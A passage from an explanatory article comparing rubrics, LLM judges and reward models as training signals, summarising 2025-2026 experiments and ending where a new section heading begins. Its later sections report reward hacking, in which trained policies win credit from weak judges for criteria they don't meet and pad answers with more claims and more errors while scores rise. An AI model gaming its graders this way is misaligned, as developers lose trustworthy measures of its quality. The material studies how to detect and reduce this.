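|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |

For GPT-5.4, much of the trouble came from subtracting deductions when combining the verdicts, which hid a difference that was visible in the scores on the positive criteria. As the intended quality rose from intermediate to excellent, the average points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3. But its deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without deductions, it ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" in 83% of tasks instead of 37%.

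Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' rubric scores. The scores separated levels poorly because answers from two different levels received the same points on a given positive criterion about three quarters of the time, as when a competent memo and an excellent one both satisfied it.

### How much JudgmentBench proves

The main weakness of the study is its measure of quality. Claude's better answers were also longer, so a program that always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones. When twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again with these new versions, the excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

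The researchers interpret this with a simple model:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Solving the equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L, the effect of being longer, and 7.0 for Q, the effect of everything else. Length therefore accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage over chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share that remains after removing length.

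For answers of equal length, the model predicts a win rate of 57.0%, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The comparison is rough because the 57.0% covers only pairs with an excellent answer, and the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Preferring longer answers isn't purely a bias in legal work, where a longer answer may be better because it covers more exceptions.

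The design has other limits. It used only three levels, and all six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. The researchers also tried profiles that were strong in some qualities and weak in others, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and pairwise choices kept a similar advantage, at 0.58 to 0.45. They tested only one rubric per task. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items concerned one of the six qualities, usually completeness. Rubrics with more items about depth and nuance might have done better.

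The result is poor evidence of tacit expertise. The researchers created the three levels from six qualities, each named and defined in a sentence, so people can write this kind of quality down. And if comparison drew on expertise that lawyers can't articulate, the most experienced lawyers should have benefited most from it, but they benefited least. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order in 55.7% of pairwise choices and 50.6% of rubric comparisons, while those with four to seven years matched it in 74.3% and 55.5%. The senior lawyers may have had a different idea of excellence from the one in the prompt.

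### Comparing answers with a rubric

Developers can choose separately whether to compare answers and whether to use written criteria, which gives four combinations.

| | No written criteria | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer | An overall mark from 1 to 10 | Rubric scores in *JudgmentBench* |
| Compare two answers | Pairwise choices in *JudgmentBench* | OpenRS and Rubric-ARM |

*JudgmentBench* changes both the judging method and the use of a rubric, so it can't show whether the lawyers did better because they compared answers or because they worked without the rubric. *RubricBench* changes only the criteria, since its judges always chose between two answers. Human-written rubrics made those judges far more accurate, so good criteria can help a judge that is already comparing answers, at least on difficult pairs. Yang and colleagues also suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons instead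 of adding up points.

### Auditing and contesting a score

Besides any gain in accuracy, written criteria help people check how a grade was reached. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, accepts that pairwise comparison did better in *JudgmentBench* but still recommends rubrics as the default for legal exams. For Nagl, a grading method must apply a stated standard and justify the result, as well as agree with human graders. People should be able to check the standard, its application to each answer, and the final decision. With a rubric, a student who loses points for omitting a legal requirement can point to the paragraph that discusses it, whereas a student whose essay loses a comparison has nothing so specific to dispute.

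Legal exams also show the limits of fixed criteria. Under German law, examiners must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, even if they expected a different one. They also must not penalise an error again when later steps follow from it. Grading by a rubric written in advance could easily break both rules, and Nagl found no study that had tested automatic graders on such cases. The law also lets examiners depart from a point scheme and doesn't require them to give a reason for every point. This supports using a rubric as a record that an examiner can overrule, but not treating its total as final.

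Defenders of rubrics can also argue that holistic judges may agree because they share biases. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. Averaging does not remove any bias the professors share, and other studies have found that grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. In *JudgmentBench*, surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings predicted the lawyers' choices with an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

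Rubrics reduce these problems but don't remove them. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 markers graded each script using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. Grading sheets narrow such gaps, but Nagl notes that markers with a shared rubric still differ in severity and interpret the same criteria differently. A rubric may also favour long answers, because they have room to cover more items. A policy trained on a rubric can satisfy its items but still lose when judges compare whole answers.

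A written standard makes some biases easier to find. If a rubric gives points for length, anyone who reads it can see that. But to measure the lawyers' preference for length, Yang and colleagues had to generate new answers and ask the lawyers to judge those too.

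## Training with each signal: controlled comparisons

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* judged a fixed set of answers, but in training the policy keeps changing, and so do its answers. A scorer used in training must also give different scores to different answers to the same prompt, because the algorithm learns only from differences in score. It must be cheap too, because one training run can need hundreds of thousands of scores.

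The fairest way to compare training signals is to train copies of one policy on the same prompts with the same algorithm, changing only the source of the scores. A few experiments come close to this.

### Sixteen equal scores

As in the translation example, GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. If all 16 answers to the head-injury question get a rubric score of 0.66, every advantage is zero. GRPO multiplies each answer's contribution to the weight update by its advantage, so the policy doesn't change, even if some answers are much better than others in a way the rubric doesn't cover.

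Now suppose one answer gets 1.0 and the other 15 still get 0.66. The average is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 0.082, so the best answer has an advantage of +3.87 and the others have −0.26. The advantages would be the same if the best answer had scored 0.67, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. If a judge rates 15 of 16 similar answers 7 out of 10 and happens to give the other an 8, GRPO pushes the policy strongly towards an ordinary answer.

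Some versions of GRPO subtract the average score without dividing by the standard deviation, including the one Tkachenko and colleagues used to test their *Rubricon* rubrics. The best answer's advantage is then 0.32 if it scores 1.0 and 0.009 if it scores 0.67. Small chance differences distort training less, but the model learns very slowly from a scorer that rates every answer almost the same.

Coarse scores produce more ties. A rubric with seven equally weighted yes/no criteria has only eight possible totals, whereas a reward model's output can take so many values that exact ties almost never happen. Avoiding ties isn't always an advantage, because two responses can be equally good, like the two sentences about the forest.

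### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores. If it gives three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, it is exactly as accurate as one that gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues show that the spacing can matter a great deal in training. They measure it with

reward variance = average of (reward − average reward)²

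taken over the answers that the policy is likely to write to a prompt. They prove that

training time ≥ C / V^(1/3)

where the training time is how long it takes to raise the average reward by a chosen amount, V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts, and C depends on the policy and the size of the improvement. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. The same limit applies to improvements in true quality.

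For a simplified policy, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the answers, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve them quickly if it scores one very good answer much higher than all the others.

To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several scorers. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of an answer and trained five reward models to reproduce its preferences, varying how many of the training answers came from the policy. They also made a compressed version of ArmoRM, which ranked answers in the same order but gave them scores that were closer together. The table shows some of the scorers, with their scores adjusted to the same overall scale.

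| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on other answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Reward model trained on a mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Reward model trained on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, using an imperfect reward model even raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass through the prompts, improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of scorers, one of which the researchers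 had deliberately designed to improve the policy slowly, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

Accuracy matters more in longer runs. With an inaccurate reward model, reward hacking makes true quality level off sooner and may make it fall. In another experiment, the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models. The least accurate one on RewardBench had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it didn't produce the best answers. The best reward model also differed between policies, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

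The main experiments used RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others. Razin and colleagues report that the theory's implications hold for GRPO too. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which should weaken the effect by enlarging small gaps between rewards, though this doesn't help if those gaps are mostly errors.

Variance doesn't matter when a developer uses a reward model only to pick the best of several finished answers, because the pick depends only on how the model ranks them. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of these picks well but predicts the results of training poorly.

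### One policy trained with different rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* includes one of the cleanest comparisons of judging with and without a rubric, because its HealthBench runs with physicians' and generated rubrics had matching runs with no rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 prompts. For each reward in the table, GPT-4o-mini rated every answer from 1 to 10, and only the information in its prompt changed. The first row shows ordinary training on expert answers, with no reward.

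| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge alone | 23.9 |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge with a rubric generated without a reference | 32.0 |
| Judge with a physician's rubric | 34.8 |
| Judge with a rubric generated from a reference | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer improved the result by 7.8 points over the judge alone, and giving it a generated rubric improved it by 8.1, so much of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge something about the right answer. A more informative comparison for rubrics gives the judge the same reference information in two forms. The result was 31.7% when the judge had it as an answer and 35.9% when it had it as a list of criteria, a gain of 4.2 points. Part of that gain may come from the extra knowledge of o3-mini, the stronger model that wrote the rubrics.

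The gap of 1.1 points between generated and physicians' rubrics is too small to mean much. Elsewhere in the paper, a run with apparently the same kind of generated rubric scored 37.2%, which suggests results can vary by a point or more. The weights also mattered surprisingly little. Removing the labels for essential, important and optional criteria gave 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. Using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

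A policy that has learned to cover lists of medical criteria is well prepared for HealthBench's rubrics, but might do less well if doctors simply chose the answer they preferred. The paper's main comparison, which used a separate set of about 20,000 medical training prompts, has a second problem. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers, so a policy could score higher by learning to write the kind of answer GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

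The researchers also trained policies on science questions and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. This is a useful check because the test is scored with an answer key. The best rubric method beat the judge alone by a relative 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The smaller gain may mean that HealthBench favours rubric training, although the subjects and training data also differ. The check is only partial because the rubrics were based on reference answers that the judge alone was not given.

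### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* directly compares rubrics with scalar reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues used DPO to train copies of the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changing only the scorer that chose and labelled the preference pairs.

| Signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
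|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge alone | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks test instructions with explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a topic to include. The IFEval figure averages four measures, and the FollowBench figure is the share of answers that meet every requirement. The last two columns are win rates against GPT-4 on general requests. The Arena-Hard win rates are adjusted for style, and the AlpacaEval win rates for length.

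Only the checklist improved the policy on all five benchmarks, and it came first on the three with explicit requirements. Skywork beat it on both general benchmarks, by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, where ArmoRM also beat the checklist. The paper's title is therefore too broad, since the results favour checklists for requests with several stated requirements and Skywork for general chat.

Even the narrower claim rests on two reward models and one small policy. The checklist also relied on a judge with 72 billion weights, while the reward models had 27 billion and 8 billion. Comparing the checklist with the judge alone is fairer because both used the same 72-billion-weight model. The checklist did better than the judge alone on every benchmark, so the paper is better evidence that checklists improve on a judge alone than that they improve on reward models. But the checklist also used programs,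 and each policy trained on the 40% of pairs that its own scorer selected, so the policies didn't learn from identical sets of answers.

The checklists worked best when the model writing them saw several answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail. When it saw only the prompt, the trained policy's IFEval score fell to 76.9, slightly below the untrained policy's, and its FollowBench score fell to 72.8. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that small differences on IFEval are probably noise, so the 2.6-point gap between checklists and reward models on that benchmark is less convincing than the gap of about 5 points on FollowBench.

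Checklist training also did less well with a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. It raised the FollowBench score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from 38.8 to 51.7, but training the model to imitate answers from a collection of chatbot conversations raised it to 55.8.

The reward models' advantage at predicting preferences was largest on safety. On RewardBench, Skywork scored 89.9% on difficult chat, 93.0% on safety and 98.1% on reasoning, compared with 80.7%, 71.4% and 88.5% for checklist scores. Viswanathan and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* as a similar finding, but low reward variance can't directly explain their result, because DPO doesn't use the size of the scores once it has the labels. The mismatch between a benchmark's answers and the policy's own is a more likely reason. RewardBench's pairs may also have clearer winners than two answers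 sampled from the same policy.

### Changing only the judge

A rubric's value as a training signal also depends on the judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* tested judges of different sizes on about 3,000 pairs, each with a good HealthBench answer and a version that o3 deliberately made worse. Rubrics made every judge more accurate, especially the smaller ones. The test favors rubrics, though, because many of the worse versions lacked facts or warnings that a rubric would list. The good answers were probably also the references used to write the rubrics.

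The researchers then trained policies with four of the judges on prompts with generated medical rubrics. The table shows the policies' scores.

| Training judge | Without a rubric (%) | With a rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 22.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 27.9 |

The smallest judge gained the most, which supports the idea that a rubric can make up for a weak judge. But the 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing and GPT-4o-mini gained 2.6 points, so the pattern depends heavily on one model.

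*Judging the Judges* (2026) keeps the rubric fixed, changes the judge, and finds that the choice of judge meaningfully affects the trained policy. Most developers of rubric rewards have used a single judge and treated that choice as a minor technical detail. The paper also proposes using several judges to supply the reward and making their disagreement part of the training signal.

A poor judge can make a policy worse than it was before training. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with known answers and changed only the checker that decided whether the policy's answer matched. One set, DeepScaleR, had mostly short numerical answers. The other, the Principia Collection, had answers such as matrices and equations, which people can write in many equivalent ways. Before this training, the policy averaged 13.3%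 on the researchers' tests.

| Checker | Trained on DeepScaleR (%) | Trained on Principia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small model trained as a checker | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a general model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of checker mattered much more when answers were hard to compare than when they were easy, when it made little difference. A checker's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the trained policy performed. On 168 difficult cases with human labels, the small checker was right 82.7% of the time and the fixed rules only 6.0%, but the rules produced the better policy. This is less surprising given that the researchers had selected cases in which the rules disagreed with o3, which was usually right. They conclude that even a slightly imperfect checker can ruin training. The score of the policy trained with the small checker fell from 12.5% to 0.4%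 on a mathematics competition, which suggests that the policy had learned to write wrong answers that the checker accepted.

In a second set of experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues compared LLM judges with scalar reward models. They trained a judge to reason about several of the policy's answers together and give each a reward. Policies trained with this judge did better on mathematics, physics and general instructions than those trained with scalar reward models or fixed rules. They also did better than policies trained with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that hadn't been trained for the task, or with judges trained on other models' answers. That last result fits the Pythia experiment, in which reward models trained on the policy's own answers had the highest variance.

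This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that LLM judges can be better training signals than scalar reward models. It doesn't show exactly why, because the judge both reasoned and compared answers with one another, while the reward models did neither.

### Newer policies and better rubrics

Many other experiments from 2026 compare one kind of rubric with another and leave out scalar reward models. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with rubrics from *Rubricon* and once with rubrics from recursive decomposition, keeping everything else the same. They scored the policies' answers to 500 other prompts against physicians' rubrics. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had been the judge in training, so they repeated the scoring with two other graders.

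| Grader | Recursive decomposition (%) | *Rubricon* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70.8 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.8 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 57.1 |

The three graders' scores for the same answers differ by up to 17 points, but all three put *Rubricon* ahead by about 3 points. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the policy only learned to score well with its training judge. The main comparison in *Rubrics as Rewards* lacks this check. The 95% confidence interval for the gap under Gemini, from 2.1 to 4.3 points, covers variation between prompts but not between training runs. Both sets of rubrics produced large gains over the starting policy, which scored about 61%, and *Rubricon* added a further, smaller gain.

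Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, deal with ties by changing how the judge uses the rubric. A frozen copy of the policy compares every pair of answers on one criterion at a time, and

reward = comparisons won / (number of answers − 1)

In a group of eight answers, one that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. The judge has to pick a winner each time, so the average reward is always 0.5, and the answers can't all approach full marks as the policy improves. The method also introduces the criteria gradually, giving each new criterion half the total weight and dividing the rest among the earlier ones.

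The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories and counted how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's. The trained model won 57.5% of the time after training on ordinary rubric scores, 69.6% with pairwise rewards, and 73.9% when the researchers also introduced the criteria gradually. Three professional annotators also preferred the final model's stories to the untrained model's, in 70.5% of comparisons, but they didn't compare the training methods with one another. On another writing benchmark, the models trained on rubric scores and on pairwise rewards alone had almost the same rating, 1210 and 1195.

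On HealthBench, pairwise comparison mattered much less. Gradually introducing criteria raised the score by 13.4% with ordinary rubric scores and by 14.6% with pairwise rewards. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably decide whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but has more difficulty deciding whether a story has a clear plot without another story for comparison.

In the same experiment, training the policy on all 13 criteria in a fixed list from the start raised the HealthBench score by 8.3%, compared with 13.5% for prompt-specific rubrics. Introducing the fixed criteria gradually closed that gap, which weakens the case for prompt-specific rubrics. However, the researchers drew the 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so a developer without such a source might not do as well.

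Smaller scorers can also compete with larger ones. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a system of 4-billion-parameter models that writes a rubric from the prompt alone and lets the judge use tools to check an answer. Although the system scores answers one at a time, it produced better policies overall than pairwise rubric systems with 8 billion parameters, under both DPO and GRPO. The advantage was clearest on instruction following, where checking a requirement with a tool can be more reliable than reading the answer.

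### What the scores cost

Scoring with a judge can take far more compute than the training itself. Viswanathan and colleagues trained each policy in about 3 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, but scoring 260,000 answers to 130,000 prompts against checklists took 92 hours on the same kind of machine. That is 736 GPU-hours, or about 10 GPU-seconds per answer. A scalar reward model needs only a small fraction of this compute.

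Most of the scoring time went to sampling 25 scores for each criterion. Scoring took 40 hours with five samples and 32 with three. The trained policies did about equally well on IFEval and InFoBench regardless of sample count, but gains on FollowBench were less consistent with fewer than 25. A developer could therefore start with five samples and take more only where the requirements are hard to judge.

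Developers using DPO pay for the scores once and can reuse the labelled pairs, while those using GRPO pay again whenever the policy writes a new group of answers. Small GRPO experiments can still be cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on judging when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 50 steps with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Each step had 32 prompts with eight answers each, so the judge scored 12,800 answers at roughly a tenth of a cent each. The rubrics averaged 7.4 criteria, and the judge checked each criterion separately.

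That run also had only a small benefit. The average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers had chosen the best of ten checkpoints using those same prompts. When they generated new answers and graded them with GPT-5.4-mini, the gain shrank to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant.

Pairwise rewards take even more computation when the judge compares answers on each criterion separately. With all 13 criteria, Motwani and colleagues' method needs 364 comparisons per prompt for eight answers and would need 1,560 for 16. They suggest a tournament that pairs answers with similar win-loss records, which could produce much the same ranking from fewer comparisons.

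Training results suggest that developers with small budgets can use rubrics written by a model instead of paying experts to write them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a policy trained on rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers scored 34.2%, compared with 34.8% for physicians' rubrics. Even rubrics from Qwen-7B, a far weaker model, gave 31.9%, well above the 23.9% from training with a judge that had no rubric.

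## How models learn to exploit each signal

Reward hacking occurs when a policy's measured reward rises while the quality the developer wants stagnates or falls. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored well. If an answer scores well because the scorer made a mistake, the policy learns to repeat whatever caused the mistake.

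Reward models, judges and rubrics fail in different ways. A reward model learns from a limited set of answers and may wrongly give a high score to a kind of answer it has never seen. A judge can misread a criterion, for example by accepting "keep an eye on him" as advice to get emergency care. A rubric can leave something out. The head-injury rubric has no criterion about false statements, so even a perfect judge would give full marks to a reply that met all four criteria but also contained false and dangerous advice.

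### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the classic demonstration of how models learn to exploit reward models. Because true quality is hard to measure, they used a "gold-standard" scorer in place of human judgement, trained reward models on its preferences, and then optimised answers against those reward models. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

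*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways researchers have since found to reduce the problem: combining several reward models, averaging the weights of several, and separating out the part of the score that depends on length. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) reported that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Developers can also collect new human comparisons during training, so that the reward model learns from the policy's latest answers, but this is slow and expensive. In experiments from 2026, policies trained with LLM judges, including judges that use rubrics, showed the same rise and fall.

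### Errors among the highest scores

The harm a scoring error does depends on which answers it affects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the formula for an ideally trained policy, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward). Suppose the rewards of the original policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and q(u) is the true quality of an answer with reward u. The trained policy's average quality is then

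average quality = ∫ q(u) exp(βu) du / ∫ exp(βu) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is a weighted average in which high-reward answers count most. When β is 1, the tenth of answers with the highest rewards gets 15% of the weight. When β is 10, it gets 63%, and the bottom half gets less than 1%. A scorer can therefore muddle the order of mediocre answers with little effect, provided that its highest scores go to the right ones.

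Zhang and colleagues conclude that a scorer must tell excellent answers from merely great ones. In their model, though, confusing the two does limited harm. If the scorer reverses the order of the best tenth and gets everything else right, even very hard training leaves the policy writing answers better than 90% of the original policy's. The policy gets worse than it was only if bad answers are among those with the highest rewards. Their model also assumes that equally good answers always get the same reward, so it can't represent a scorer that gives the longer of two equally good answers a higher reward.

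Reward models and rubrics can both fail to distinguish between excellent answers. A reward model needs examples of such answers to learn from, and the policy rarely writes them. Developers can get these from a stronger model, but the reward model may then learn to reward that model's style. Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 answers from stronger models to 5,000 from the policy, but this did not make their reward model any better at guiding the policy. Other researchers have succeeded with far larger datasets. A rubric can ignore style, but two strong answers may both meet every criterion and get the same score.

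The researchers measured how often this matters by comparing rubric scores with GPT-4.1's overall preferences, counting ties as errors. When GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics from the prompt alone, the scores matched its preferences in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. GPT-4.1 then revised the rubrics by comparing four pairs of strong answers from various models and adding criteria that distinguished them. For one patient with serious symptoms, it required the answer to say that urgent imaging was necessary. Accuracy on the stronger model's pairs rose to only 47.9%.

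The revised rubrics were nevertheless much better for training. On medical prompts, a policy trained on the original rubrics beat a reference model 21.7% of the time, while one trained on the revised rubrics beat it 34.4% of the time. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the revised rubrics didn't decline until late in training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, but HealthBench scores also rose, from 30.0% to 35.1%.

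### When the judge misreads the rubric

You can't tell from a falling gold score whether the judge misread the rubric or the rubric left something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, separates these two causes better than any other experiment here.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical or science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training. Since the rubrics were the same, any disagreement had to come from how the judges applied them. On medical answers the model gave before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's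 majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%, so GPT-4o-mini served as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

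Suppose the policy's reply to the head-injury question newly earns 0.7 for naming danger signs and 0.3 for suggesting that the user note the time of the fall. If the whole panel agrees that the reply suggests noting the time but finds that it names no danger signs, the exploitation rate for that reply is 0.7/1.0, or 70%.

| Training judge | Medical (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39 to 65 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
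| Strong | Stayed between 15 and 21 | Stayed between 19 and 28 |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of what the policy newly got credit for was wrong, according to all three panel judges. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so a more capable policy didn't avoid the problem.

The rate is a share, so it can rise just because real improvements are running out, which probably explains part of the increase. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 24.6% to about 38% by step 250 and then fell to 36%, while the weak judge's score kept rising. HealthBench scores also rose, from 21.4% to 29.3%, and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, HealthBench scores reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

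Requiring all three panel judges to reject a criterion makes the measure conservative, but the panel can still be wrong. On a separate set of answers, the panel's unanimous rejections matched medical experts' "fail" labels with a macro F1 of 0.805, similar to the agreement between human experts on comparable benchmarks.

The researchers used GPT models to sort 53,447 of the training judges' mistakes into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted something related but too vague or different. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Both judges already had instructions to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion, so clearer instructions may not help much. Splitting criteria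 with several parts is a more promising way to reduce the first type of mistake.

Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write answers, and calculated how probable the policy would find those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

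The gap, averaged per token, is usually negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the training judge's own score did not reveal this peak, because it kept rising until the end of the run or nearly so.

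In the same test, the untrained policy scored 75% on the medical questions when the rubric was in its prompt. Without the rubric, it never scored above 38% during training with the weak judge. The policy could apparently meet many of the rubrics' criteria from the start, and training brought out only a small part of that ability.

### When the rubric leaves something out

The strong judge misread far fewer criteria, so its medical run is a better test of the rubrics themselves. The panel compared the trained policy's answers with the original policy's, both with and without the rubrics. When it used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4%. Both methods gave a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the trained policy won with the rubrics and the original won without them.

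The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Overall quality still fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one. In the medical runs, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, as rated by GPT-5.4. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

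A likely explanation is that the rubrics rewarded adding content far more than avoiding mistakes. Across the 12,956 criteria the researchers classified, 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or other unwanted content. It is easy to list facts that a good answer should mention, but impossible to list every false or irrelevant thing that a bad answer might say.

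The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. During training, the share of "include" criteria that its answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, meeting more "include" criteria correlated with making more incorrect claims (0.20), but hardly at all with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

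These are only correlations, and the researchers ran each setting once. Showing that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline would require changing the balance and training again, which they suggest as a next step.

The panel's "rubric-free" preference also needs careful interpretation, because the judges still had written instructions. These listed five qualities, including conciseness, and told judges to pay special attention to factual errors. Judges were also told to score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. Judges with these instructions will mark down a policy that writes long lists. In *JudgmentBench*, by contrast, lawyers comparing whole answers favoured longer ones. A comparison without a rubric therefore isn't a neutral measure of quality, and this panel consisted entirely of language models. The fall in factual correctness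 is more worrying than the fall in conciseness, since few users would accept more errors in exchange for a fuller answer.

The same policy's score on HealthBench rose from 21% to 31%. This isn't fully independent evidence of improvement, because HealthBench also uses rubrics, and most of their weight rewards including content. When the panel compared answers to HealthBench prompts without the rubrics, it preferred the original policy in 57% of the cases with a clear winner. A developer who trains on rubrics and tests only on them could miss this kind of decline.

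### Reasoning judges and a convincing trick

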